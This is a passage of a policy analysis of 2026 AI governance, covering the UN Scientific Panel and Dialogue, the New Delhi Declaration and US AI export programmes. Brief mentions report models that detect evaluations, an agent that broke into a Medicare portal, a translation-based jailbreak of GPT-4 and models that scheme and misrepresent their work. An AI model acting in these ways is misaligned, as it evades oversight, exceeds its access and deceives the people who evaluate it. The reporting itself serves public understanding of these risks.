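The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that she urged the organization to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Newsday identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". In a longer version of the statement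 in the Inquirer, she also complained that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and that the UN had chosen the Panel in a "nontransparent way".

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and said that the bloc had consistently asked for international frameworks that include its members fairly. Spain and Costa Rica had steered the negotiations, and Spain's delegate said that AI creates an interdependence that requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The British delegate asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

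These speakers explained why they wanted the Panel, but the UN's account doesn't record any of them answering the American point about the mandate. There is a good answer in Article 13 of the UN Charter, which requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social, educational and other fields. A report on AI by 40 experts is such a study. Whether the mandate would cover a UN regulator for AI is a harder question, but nobody had asked the Assembly to create one.

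The complaint about selection is stronger. Guterres said two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, after which governments received one list of 40 to approve or reject. But governments had accepted that procedure in August without a vote. The list also gave the United States and China two members each, the maximum.

Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to Russian state institutions and a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. Other governments can check these claims, which makes them more useful than a general warning about authoritarian influence.

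### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, also counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives only 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The best available country count is 163, because it comes from the organisers after the event.

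Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, overstating the number by 30. In November he said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never joined any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because it would leave at most 82 UN members with such experience, and about 100 countries had attended the New Delhi summit. He probably meant the main intergovernmental initiatives. His underlying point is sound, because most developing countries have had no part in those initiatives, and any UN member could come to Geneva without an invitation from a host government.

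Guterres had expanded his requests since February. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He wanted a human to make every high-stakes decision in justice, health care and policing. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would test any system a child can access, with independent oversight, before deploying it. They would also block and report sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person who can help.

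Guterres listed nuclear energy with aviation and medicine among the technologies that people trust most, and said they earned this trust because governments held their makers to account. Kratsios had used nuclear power in New Delhi as an example of what fear can destroy. Nuclear power is a poor example for Guterres too, and aviation a much better one, since countries including Germany regulated their reactors strictly and still closed them.

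The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
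- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Only the fourth point plainly conflicts with Kratsios's view, and in it the co-chairs described the UN's role only as that of a "distinctive convening platform". Guterres's most demanding request, common baselines for frontier systems, is not among the four points.

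The consultations before the meeting, in which organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, help to explain why. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members are developing countries that build no frontier models. They could use computers and trained staff at once, but have less reason to spend effort on tests for models that only American and Chinese companies make.

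That ranking gives some support to Kratsios's claim that a focus on risk serves developing countries badly. But a government can put capacity first without rejecting safety. Capacity and safety also overlap, because a country needs skilled people and computing power to test whether a model is safe in its own languages.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the office that Kratsios runs. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", according to Tanner and colleagues. Sending an adviser to a meeting with more than 60 ministers was a way to show low regard for it while keeping a voice, with little effort, in a forum that Kratsios had criticised by name five months earlier.

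The most practical proposal in Geneva came from Costa Rica and was modest enough that Washington might tolerate it. It called for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning that countries would share basic terms, risk categories, documentation and incident-reporting formats so that their separate rules could work together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treats this as an achievable start and says the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. A shared format would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but if countries had also agreed on points of contact, the warning could have gone to one of them instead of an inbox for tips from the public.

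### The Panel's first report and its independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. A full report is due in 2027.

The Panel's findings support both of Guterres's New Delhi speeches. On control, the Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. On knowledge, it reports that developers design most safety tests and choose much of the data that government experts see. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The Panel calls the outcome an "evidence dilemma"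 because governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His claim is that nobody has shown these systems to be safe, and it includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies, because doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. The Panel was less restrained in the text, where it wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the fund Guterres proposed "may help". It also assumed that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". An American official could fairly object that scientists should not assume which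 institution ought to lead.

A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the report leaves open how the Panel's independence "is understood, secured and demonstrated". Virginia Dignum is not a hostile critic, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The question covers three kinds of outside influence:

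- **Governments.** During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. The final resolution has members serve in a personal capacity.
- **Companies.** Members must disclose financial and professional conflicts of interest, but may have them. Silvio Savarese, for example, has led AI research at the software company Salesforce.
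- **The UN.** No UN employee may be a member, but UN staff run the secretariat. Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told the first meeting that its coordinator would be Amandeep Gill, his own technology envoy, who had publicly defended the UN's role in AI against American criticism.

The Panel's disclaimer adds to the difficulty. In it, the Panel states that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member necessarily endorses every point, but does not identify who disagreed with what. The procedures the British delegate asked for in February would help. The doubts about independence do not make the findings wrong. They matter more where the evidence is thin and readers have to rely on the experts' judgement than for the figures on computing power, which anyone can check against the sources the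 Panel cites.

Working quickly also leaves the AI Panel less time for review. It has a year, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for such bodies, takes six to seven years over each assessment cycle. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the longer cycle is slow but allows extensive review.

### Is AI outpacing governments?

The Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this by estimating how long each task takes a skilled person, then finding the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time. In the data the Panel reproduces, the doubling time was 4.6 months since October 2024 and 6.6 months over a longer period.

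The next Dialogue comes ten months after the first. Growth over that time is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into it:

- With a doubling time of seven months, 2^(10/7) ≈ 2.7.
- With a doubling time of four months, 2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7.

At these rates, if an agent could complete a task that takes a person one working day when delegates met in Geneva, an agent could complete a task that takes roughly three to six working days when they meet in New York. A description of AI agents that was accurate at the first meeting could be badly out of date by the second. Even at the slower rate, the length of the tasks agents can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, which is a good reason not to copy the climate panel's timetable.

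The Panel also recorded that the best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of 2,500 very difficult questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Panel's figure therefore appeared out of date within months, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable because Claude Fable 5.2 had access to tools.

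These figures do not measure governance. The METR figure covers software and research tasks, and being able to handle a task five times as long does not make an agent five times as dangerous. The trend could also slow down or speed up before May. The Panel can publish briefs during the ten months between meetings, and it released one on AI capacity-building on 22 November.

Some rules also do not need to change as fast as the technology. Investigators examine air crashes whether the aircraft has propellers or jet engines. Similarly, a duty to tell a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its servers would apply however capable the agent was. Rapid progress is a much bigger problem for rules that list dangerous abilities or set technical thresholds, which need frequent revision.

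The evidence therefore supports Guterres's claim better on understanding than on governance. The Medicare breach illustrates the lack of understanding more clearly than any growth rate, because OpenAI itself was slow to find out what its agent had done. Governments have been slow to make rules partly by choice, since they could require incident reporting without waiting for better science.

### A framework within a year

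By September 2026 some AI developers were calling for a pause. Guterres told reporters on 16 September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, uneven and impossible to verify, and that slowing AI down would take "more than good intentions", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

He made a fuller proposal on 23 November in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit that the UN hosted with Barbados. He called on governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists among its parts common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted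 countries to develop the framework within a year. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) describes him as increasingly vocal about AI as the end of his term approached.

Guterres's call for independent oversight of frontier models goes well beyond what he had asked for in New Delhi. When Kratsios warned in February against centralized control, the UN was offering a report and a two-day meeting. Independent oversight is closer to what Kratsios feared, although much depends on who does it. National institutes that check each other's results would be very different from a UN inspectorate, and Guterres did not choose between them.

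The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build the framework. The Council is the one UN body that could make such rules binding, but the only binding agreement he called for in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) was a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested a route that does not need the UN. She said a country should be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and should make this "a condition of the sale". This is the kind of local governance Kratsios recommends, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could decline to sell there. Small countries would have more leverage if many of them demanded the condition together.

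A year is a short time to agree on a framework with so many parts. Governments agreed on the nuclear accident treaty in less time, but it covered a single duty and followed a disaster. A similar duty to report serious AI incidents looks feasible by November 2027. Independent oversight of frontier models does not, at least while the United States opposes it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be there to press for either. In Bridgetown, he conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to a few companies. His successor cannot abolish the Global Dialogue, which belongs to the General Assembly, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority.

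## What does the New Delhi Declaration commit anyone to, and why did the United States sign it?

A government that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration could do nothing about it for years without breaking a promise. The declaration is about 900 words long and mentions ten projects and documents, but endorsing it did not sign a government up to any of them. The American signature therefore conflicts very little with Kratsios's rejection of global governance. The United States' reason for signing is less clear, because its government does not seem to have given one publicly.

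### Seven pillars and their verbs

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a preamble, a conclusion and a section for each of the summit's seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, or pillars. In each section the endorsers make general remarks about AI and then mention one or more projects.

| Pillar | Project or document | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | take note of |
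| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying uses of AI that have worked elsewhere | take note of |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and tests, with a guidance note | recognize the development of |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | take note of |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform, without a name, for exchanging knowledge | take note of the development of |
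| Human Capital | Principles on reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development | take note of |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles on resilient and efficient AI | recognize |
| (same pillar) | A playbook on AI infrastructure | take note of |

Diplomats "take note of" a document to acknowledge that it exists. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The summit was not a UN meeting, but the same foreign ministries write both kinds of text. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable, because it usually implies that the signatory accepts something as true or worthwhile. Governments usually "welcome" or "endorse" a project they support, and they "agree" or "commit" to do something specific when they intend to act.

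The declaration takes note of charters, which does not commit its signatories to join them. According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for specific projects that it thought duplicated UN work. The United States was also free to sign the declaration without supporting every project.

Three sentences in the declaration come closest to a promise. In the preamble, the endorsers "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. Under the seventh pillar, they recognize that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us". In the conclusion, they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". None of the three has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

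A text like this can still have some influence, because negotiators like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted. When Swiss officials draft a declaration for the 2027 summit, they can point to phrases that the United States and China both signed in New Delhi. They will find it harder to include wording that the New Delhi drafters left out.

### The security paragraph and the missing words

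Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The last phrase is broad enough to cover legislation, including both the EU's AI Act and the lighter national framework Kratsios wanted from Congress. But the drafters listed the industry measures before public policy and wrote that policy should enable innovation. MeriTalk notes that this framing matches the Trump administration's positions.

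The New Delhi Declaration uses "security" where earlier summits used "safety". The two overlap, but security mostly concerns people who attack or misuse a system, while safety also covers unintended harm, such as when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending. The American and British governments made a similar change in 2025, when each removed "safety" from the name of its AI safety institute.

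The word "safety" does not appear anywhere in the declaration. Neither do "risk", "governance", "regulation", "human rights", "United Nations", "frontier", "inclusive" or "sustainable".

Readers who saw only the early coverage could reasonably have thought that the United States had reversed its opposition to global AI governance. Nolan described the agreement as centered on inclusive, human-centric AI, with ethical safeguards and transparency. The National quoted a commitment to "advancing shared global priorities in AI governance", a phrase that is not in the declaration and probably comes from a summary of it.

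The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as part of "strengthening global AI governance". Under a broad definition of global governance that includes voluntary platforms and shared reference documents, the Commission was right, and the United States joined a very mild form of it. Kratsios evidently used the term to mean rules and central institutions, and the declaration contains neither.

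The New Delhi Declaration differs most from earlier summit texts in how it describes the problem. At Bletchley Park, governments including the United States and China declared that companies building frontier AI "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", as Fortune (2023) reported. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The nearest equivalent in the New Delhi text is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

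The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). Of those adjectives, the New Delhi endorsers applied only "secure" and "trustworthy" to AI in general ("open" appears only in "open-source"). The Paris signatories also called for more international cooperation on AI governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

However, none of the earlier declarations was binding either. Fortune found few firm commitments at Bletchley Park, and CSIS found few concrete actions in Paris. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, says the previous summits were not designed to produce binding international standards. The New Delhi endorsers therefore gave up a joint statement, signed by both leading AI powers, that the most capable models might be very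 dangerous, but they did not give up any enforceable rule.

### A text that was ready before the speech

Some of the words missing from the declaration were in earlier plans. Before the summit, AI Spectrum India listed two of the pillars as "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the declaration they became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group says the Trusted AI Commons was originally called the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during negotiations. The group thinks governments softened the text "under external pressure", but does not say where the pressure came from.

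The United States seems the most likely source of the changes. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* reported American concerns in Paris about the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI. In its Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told a federal agency to remove references to diversity, equity, inclusion and climate change from its guide to AI risk. This evidence is good but circumstantial. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, and India wanted as many signatures as possible, so either might have proposed some of the changes.

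The project still covers safety despite its change of name. *India AI Summit*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, describes the Trusted AI Commons as an open repository of technical safety resources, including benchmarks, auditing tools and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The organisers had not yet opened the repository to the public when DGA Group wrote about it in February.

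European documents show when the drafters finished:

- 15 January: the European Commission had announced that it intended to enter discussions on a summit declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026).
- 10 February: EU officials circulated a "revised" text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Apart from small corrections of language and a blank list of countries, it is the declaration that India published eleven days later.
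- 13 February: the Council of the EU sent member states the same wording for endorsement. They handled it as a "non-binding instrument", a label in the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

The governments had therefore removed the contentious words at least ten days before Kratsios spoke. His speech did not weaken the declaration, and he or his staff almost certainly knew what was in it when he rejected global governance. The EU documents also show that the final text gives 19 February as the date of the gathering because the drafters had filled it in beforehand.

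India said it held the text back from Friday to Saturday to collect more signatures. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying "We are just trying to maximise the number." He had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped for over 80. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that the declaration had still not appeared on Saturday afternoon. When it came out that evening, 86 countries had signed. Vaishnaw's explanation fits the evidence well, since the number rose and the wording did not change. Indian officials may also have been waiting for a particular government, but nothing published so far points to one.

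### From 88 endorsers to 92

The first list had 88 names: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances projects in poor rural areas. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91.

The foreign ministry's page now lists 90 countries and the two organisations, and Colombia seems to have been the 92nd signatory. The copy that the Indian embassy in Belgrade posted has 89 names, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Bangladesh, the other late signatory, must therefore have signed before those three.

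All 27 EU members signed individually as well as through the EU. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Governments with such different interests could agree because the text required little of them. Argentina, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey are not on the list, but this does not prove that they objected, since some may not have sent anyone with the authority to sign.

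### Why did Washington sign?

The United States most likely signed because it could please India without giving anything up. The facts behind both points are well documented, but the motive is an inference, as it is in every other explanation anyone has offered.

Signing required little of the United States because the declaration contains no rule that an American company would have to follow and no request for money, and it creates no international regulator. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that American support after the refusal in Paris showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Her inference is reasonable because the same administration turned down a text that included governance, inclusion and sustainability, and a year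 later signed one without them.

Britain's behaviour suggests that governments changed their minds for reasons besides the wording. Like the United States, Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, writes that both governments said the statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security. Yet Britain signed the New Delhi text, which contains one vague paragraph on security. Either the British government had lowered its standards or the diplomatic setting influenced it more than it had admitted.

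The setting was unusually favourable to the United States. India joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership on 20 February, the day of Kratsios's speech. In a joint statement quoted by Arab News, the two governments also promised a global approach that would be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", so Washington evidently does not object to a global approach as such.

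India's foreign ministry called these agreements a milestone in relations with the United States, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). Nolan notes that India's purchases of Russian oil had recently strained those relations. American officials had just obtained much of what they came for, so refusing to sign a harmless text would have embarrassed their host for little gain. Refusing could also have hurt business, since the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the summit as an occasion to offer American technology to allies.

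The references to sovereignty probably helped a little by making the declaration easier to defend at home, though they gave Washington no reason to want it. The endorsers promise to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and they describe the Charter as respecting national laws. Both phrases address Kratsios's complaint about sacrificing self-determination. But a non-binding text cannot take away a country's sovereignty, and many other governments also like such language.

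Brookings suggests, more hopefully, that the signature "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation". The administration's other actions give this only limited support. On 12 February, two days after the final wording had reached EU governments, the United States voted against the appointment of the UN Scientific Panel, which has no power to bind anyone. Washington was therefore not willing to support an initiative just because it was non-binding. The Panel is a standing UN body whose annual reports could criticise American policy, and the declaration set up nothing comparable.

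Participation would be better evidence for the Brookings reading than the signature is. If American government institutions contributed tests to the Trusted AI Commons, for example, they would be spending effort on cooperation. Signing takes so little effort that it is consistent with either real openness or diplomatic courtesy.

### The companies' commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are separate from the declaration, and AI developers rather than governments signed them. DGA Group names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI among the signatories. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the two commitments.

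Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* explains that the usage statistics developers publish under the first are meant to show how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity in different sectors. Governments cannot easily collect such data, because the company that runs a chatbot holds the records of what people ask it to do. A labour ministry could use the statistics to see, for instance, whether accountants mostly ask AI to check their work or to do it for them. But companies choose what to publish, and a company whose product replaces workers has a reason to present its figures favourably.

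Under the second commitment, developers and governments will build datasets and benchmarks for languages and cultures that current tests neglect. Participants keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. This makes joining easier, but two companies may publish Hindi or Swahili results that nobody can compare.

This second commitment is more relevant to safety than some critics acknowledge. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that they could get OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Developers have since improved their safeguards, but a company that tests only in English would miss this kind of gap.

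Even so, neither commitment requires a developer to act on what it finds. A company could publish evidence that its model helps with bioweapons when prompted in Zulu, release the model anyway and keep both promises. Under the Seoul commitments, it would at least have had to set a limit in advance and promise to respect it.

### Did the summit drop safety?

Kak called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". DFRLab says the declaration lacks enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda, and mechanisms to deal with bias, misuse of surveillance and the displacement of workers. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* calls the cautious phrasing a retreat from "even modest collective ambition" and says the organisers largely sidelined the UN's work on AI. It also warns that the many new charters and platforms could duplicate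 old ones. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits the organisers for involving groups other than governments, but objects that nobody set up a way to track whether participants keep their voluntary commitments.

The complaint about tracking would be the easiest to fix, since a public table of who had promised what and what they had delivered would not require a treaty or a regulator. The Seoul commitments show the need for such a table, because outsiders had to work out for themselves which companies had never published their safety frameworks.

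In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) blame corporate influence and the exclusion of civil society. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House office that Kratsios now runs, who noted that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept other people away. These are fair criticisms of the event, but they do not explain the declaration's wording, because the drafters had finished by 10 February. If companies shaped the text, they did so earlier and in private, so a seat at the summit would not have helped their critics.

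Defenders of the summit answer that its purpose was access to AI. Singh (2026), of Carnegie India, argues that spreading AI to the people it usually reaches last is a legitimate aim for international cooperation and should not have to wait for governments to settle questions of safety. A Carnegie Endowment interview with Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI and now sits on the UN Scientific Panel, aims to correct the "narrative" that India left frontier risks behind. The safety tools planned for the Trusted AI Commons support this defence, at least for the technical work.

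Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he recalls conversations in New Delhi about crop yields, public services and jobs, and treats them as necessary for a safety agenda that the rest of the world can join. This is a good argument about participation, because a government with no stake in AI has little reason to send experts to a meeting on how to test it.

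Cuéllar also defends weak first steps, arguing that international progress looks messy while it is happening. He cites the end of smallpox, cuts in nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But the Montreal Protocol set binding schedules for phasing out chemicals and restricted trade with countries that did not join, and the largest cuts in nuclear weapons came through treaties with inspections. These precedents fit better with the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential", and that governments should build on them to reach binding ones.

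The defenders are right that poor countries' access to AI deserves a summit, but they have not shown why holding one required governments to leave the risks out of the declaration. A farmer who relies on an AI system for advice about pesticides needs it to be safe as well as cheap, and the Paris signatories included both access and safety in a very short statement. Cuéllar himself thinks people still do not take the loss of control over AI seriously enough, and cites early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing.

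## What did Washington offer instead, and could other countries rely on it?

The United States offered to sell other countries its AI, help them pay for it and let them run much of it inside their own borders. Countries can rely on some of this, because chips that a government already owns will keep working whatever Washington decides. But American models that governments use over the internet can become unavailable in an evening, as two of the most capable did in June 2026.

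### Owning AI without building all of it

In New Delhi Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He thought full self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because the AI stack is so complex, with layers that include energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. He told governments to adopt the best components now, while their own companies work on alternatives. He said American firms would build the infrastructure ("They build it; it's yours"), sensitive data would stay in the country, and local engineers could adapt American models to local languages.

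Much of this is good advice. A country of ten million people that waited until it could make its own advanced chips might wait for decades, and its hospitals and schools would lack useful software in the meantime. In February, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, published a report that began from a similar premise. Kerry (2026), a contributor to the report, summarises its argument in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Countries depend on each other at so many layers of the stack that none can develop AI entirely alone, not even the United States or China. The report recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government seeks sovereignty where it is beneficial and feasible.

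The two approaches differ on how to handle the remaining dependence. A government that wanted to manage it would identify the layer whose loss would do the most harm and find a second supplier for it. Kratsios put more weight on ownership, but a customer can own only some of the layers. A ministry can own the building, the chips and its data. It usually rents the best models, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release those models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

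As the summit opened, Chavez (2026) made a similar criticism in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, writing that Washington was offering sovereignty "on its terms" while many countries were trying to depend less on the United States. Every supplier sells on its own terms, and a buyer can protect itself against one American company by keeping a contract with another, but that protection fails if the American government stops both companies from supplying it.

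### How the programmes work

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under it, companies form a consortium and propose a package for foreign customers. The law firm Baker Botts says the commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting three other cabinet secretaries and Kratsios's office. A chosen consortium gets faster reviews of its export licences, priority for federal credit, help from American diplomats and a coordinated response from the agencies involved.

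The U.S. Department of Commerce distinguishes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium offers the full stack to any approved buyer, and these packages form a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. For example, a transport ministry that already has a data centre might want only a model and some applications.

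Chinese companies and technologies cannot be part of a package, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The exclusion serves American security policy and reduces the risk of hidden access by China, but a government that wants a Chinese model as a backup has to arrange that separately.

In New Delhi, Kratsios announced several additions to the programme. Under one of them, the National Champions Initiative, the White House says the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package for that country. An Indian company with good speech models for Indian languages could supply those models, for example, while American companies supplied the chips and the cloud. This addresses the charge of dependence more directly than anything else on offer, though a local company gains little bargaining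 power if the Americans could easily replace what it supplies.

The money comes through several channels, most of which existed already:

- The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans.
- The International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects in developing countries.
- The Trade and Development Agency pays for early work such as feasibility studies.
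- The Millennium Challenge Corporation gives grants to poor countries that pass tests of good governance.
- The Treasury is setting up a new fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI.

The White House also lists the State Department and the Small Business Administration, which mainly helps small American sellers. Much of this finance comes as loans, and AI chips go out of date within a few years. A government that buys chips with a ten-year loan could still be repaying it after replacing them.

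The US Tech Prosperity Corps, a new part of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers with technical skills to help partner countries use AI in public services. The program addresses a shortage of these skills, but the benefit will last only if the volunteers train local staff before they leave.

Lastly, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, will help industry develop standards for AI agents under the AI Agent Standards Initiative. No country receives anything directly from this initiative. But if agents from different companies worked with the same systems in the same way, a customer could replace one agent without rebuilding everything around it. That would do more to prevent lock-in than Kratsios's assurance that America is not pursuing it.

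### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were then Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Mythos is especially good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that since April Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected companies and agencies, so they could fix their systems. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

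On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, putting both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The order covered a ministry in New Delhi, a Canadian programmer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

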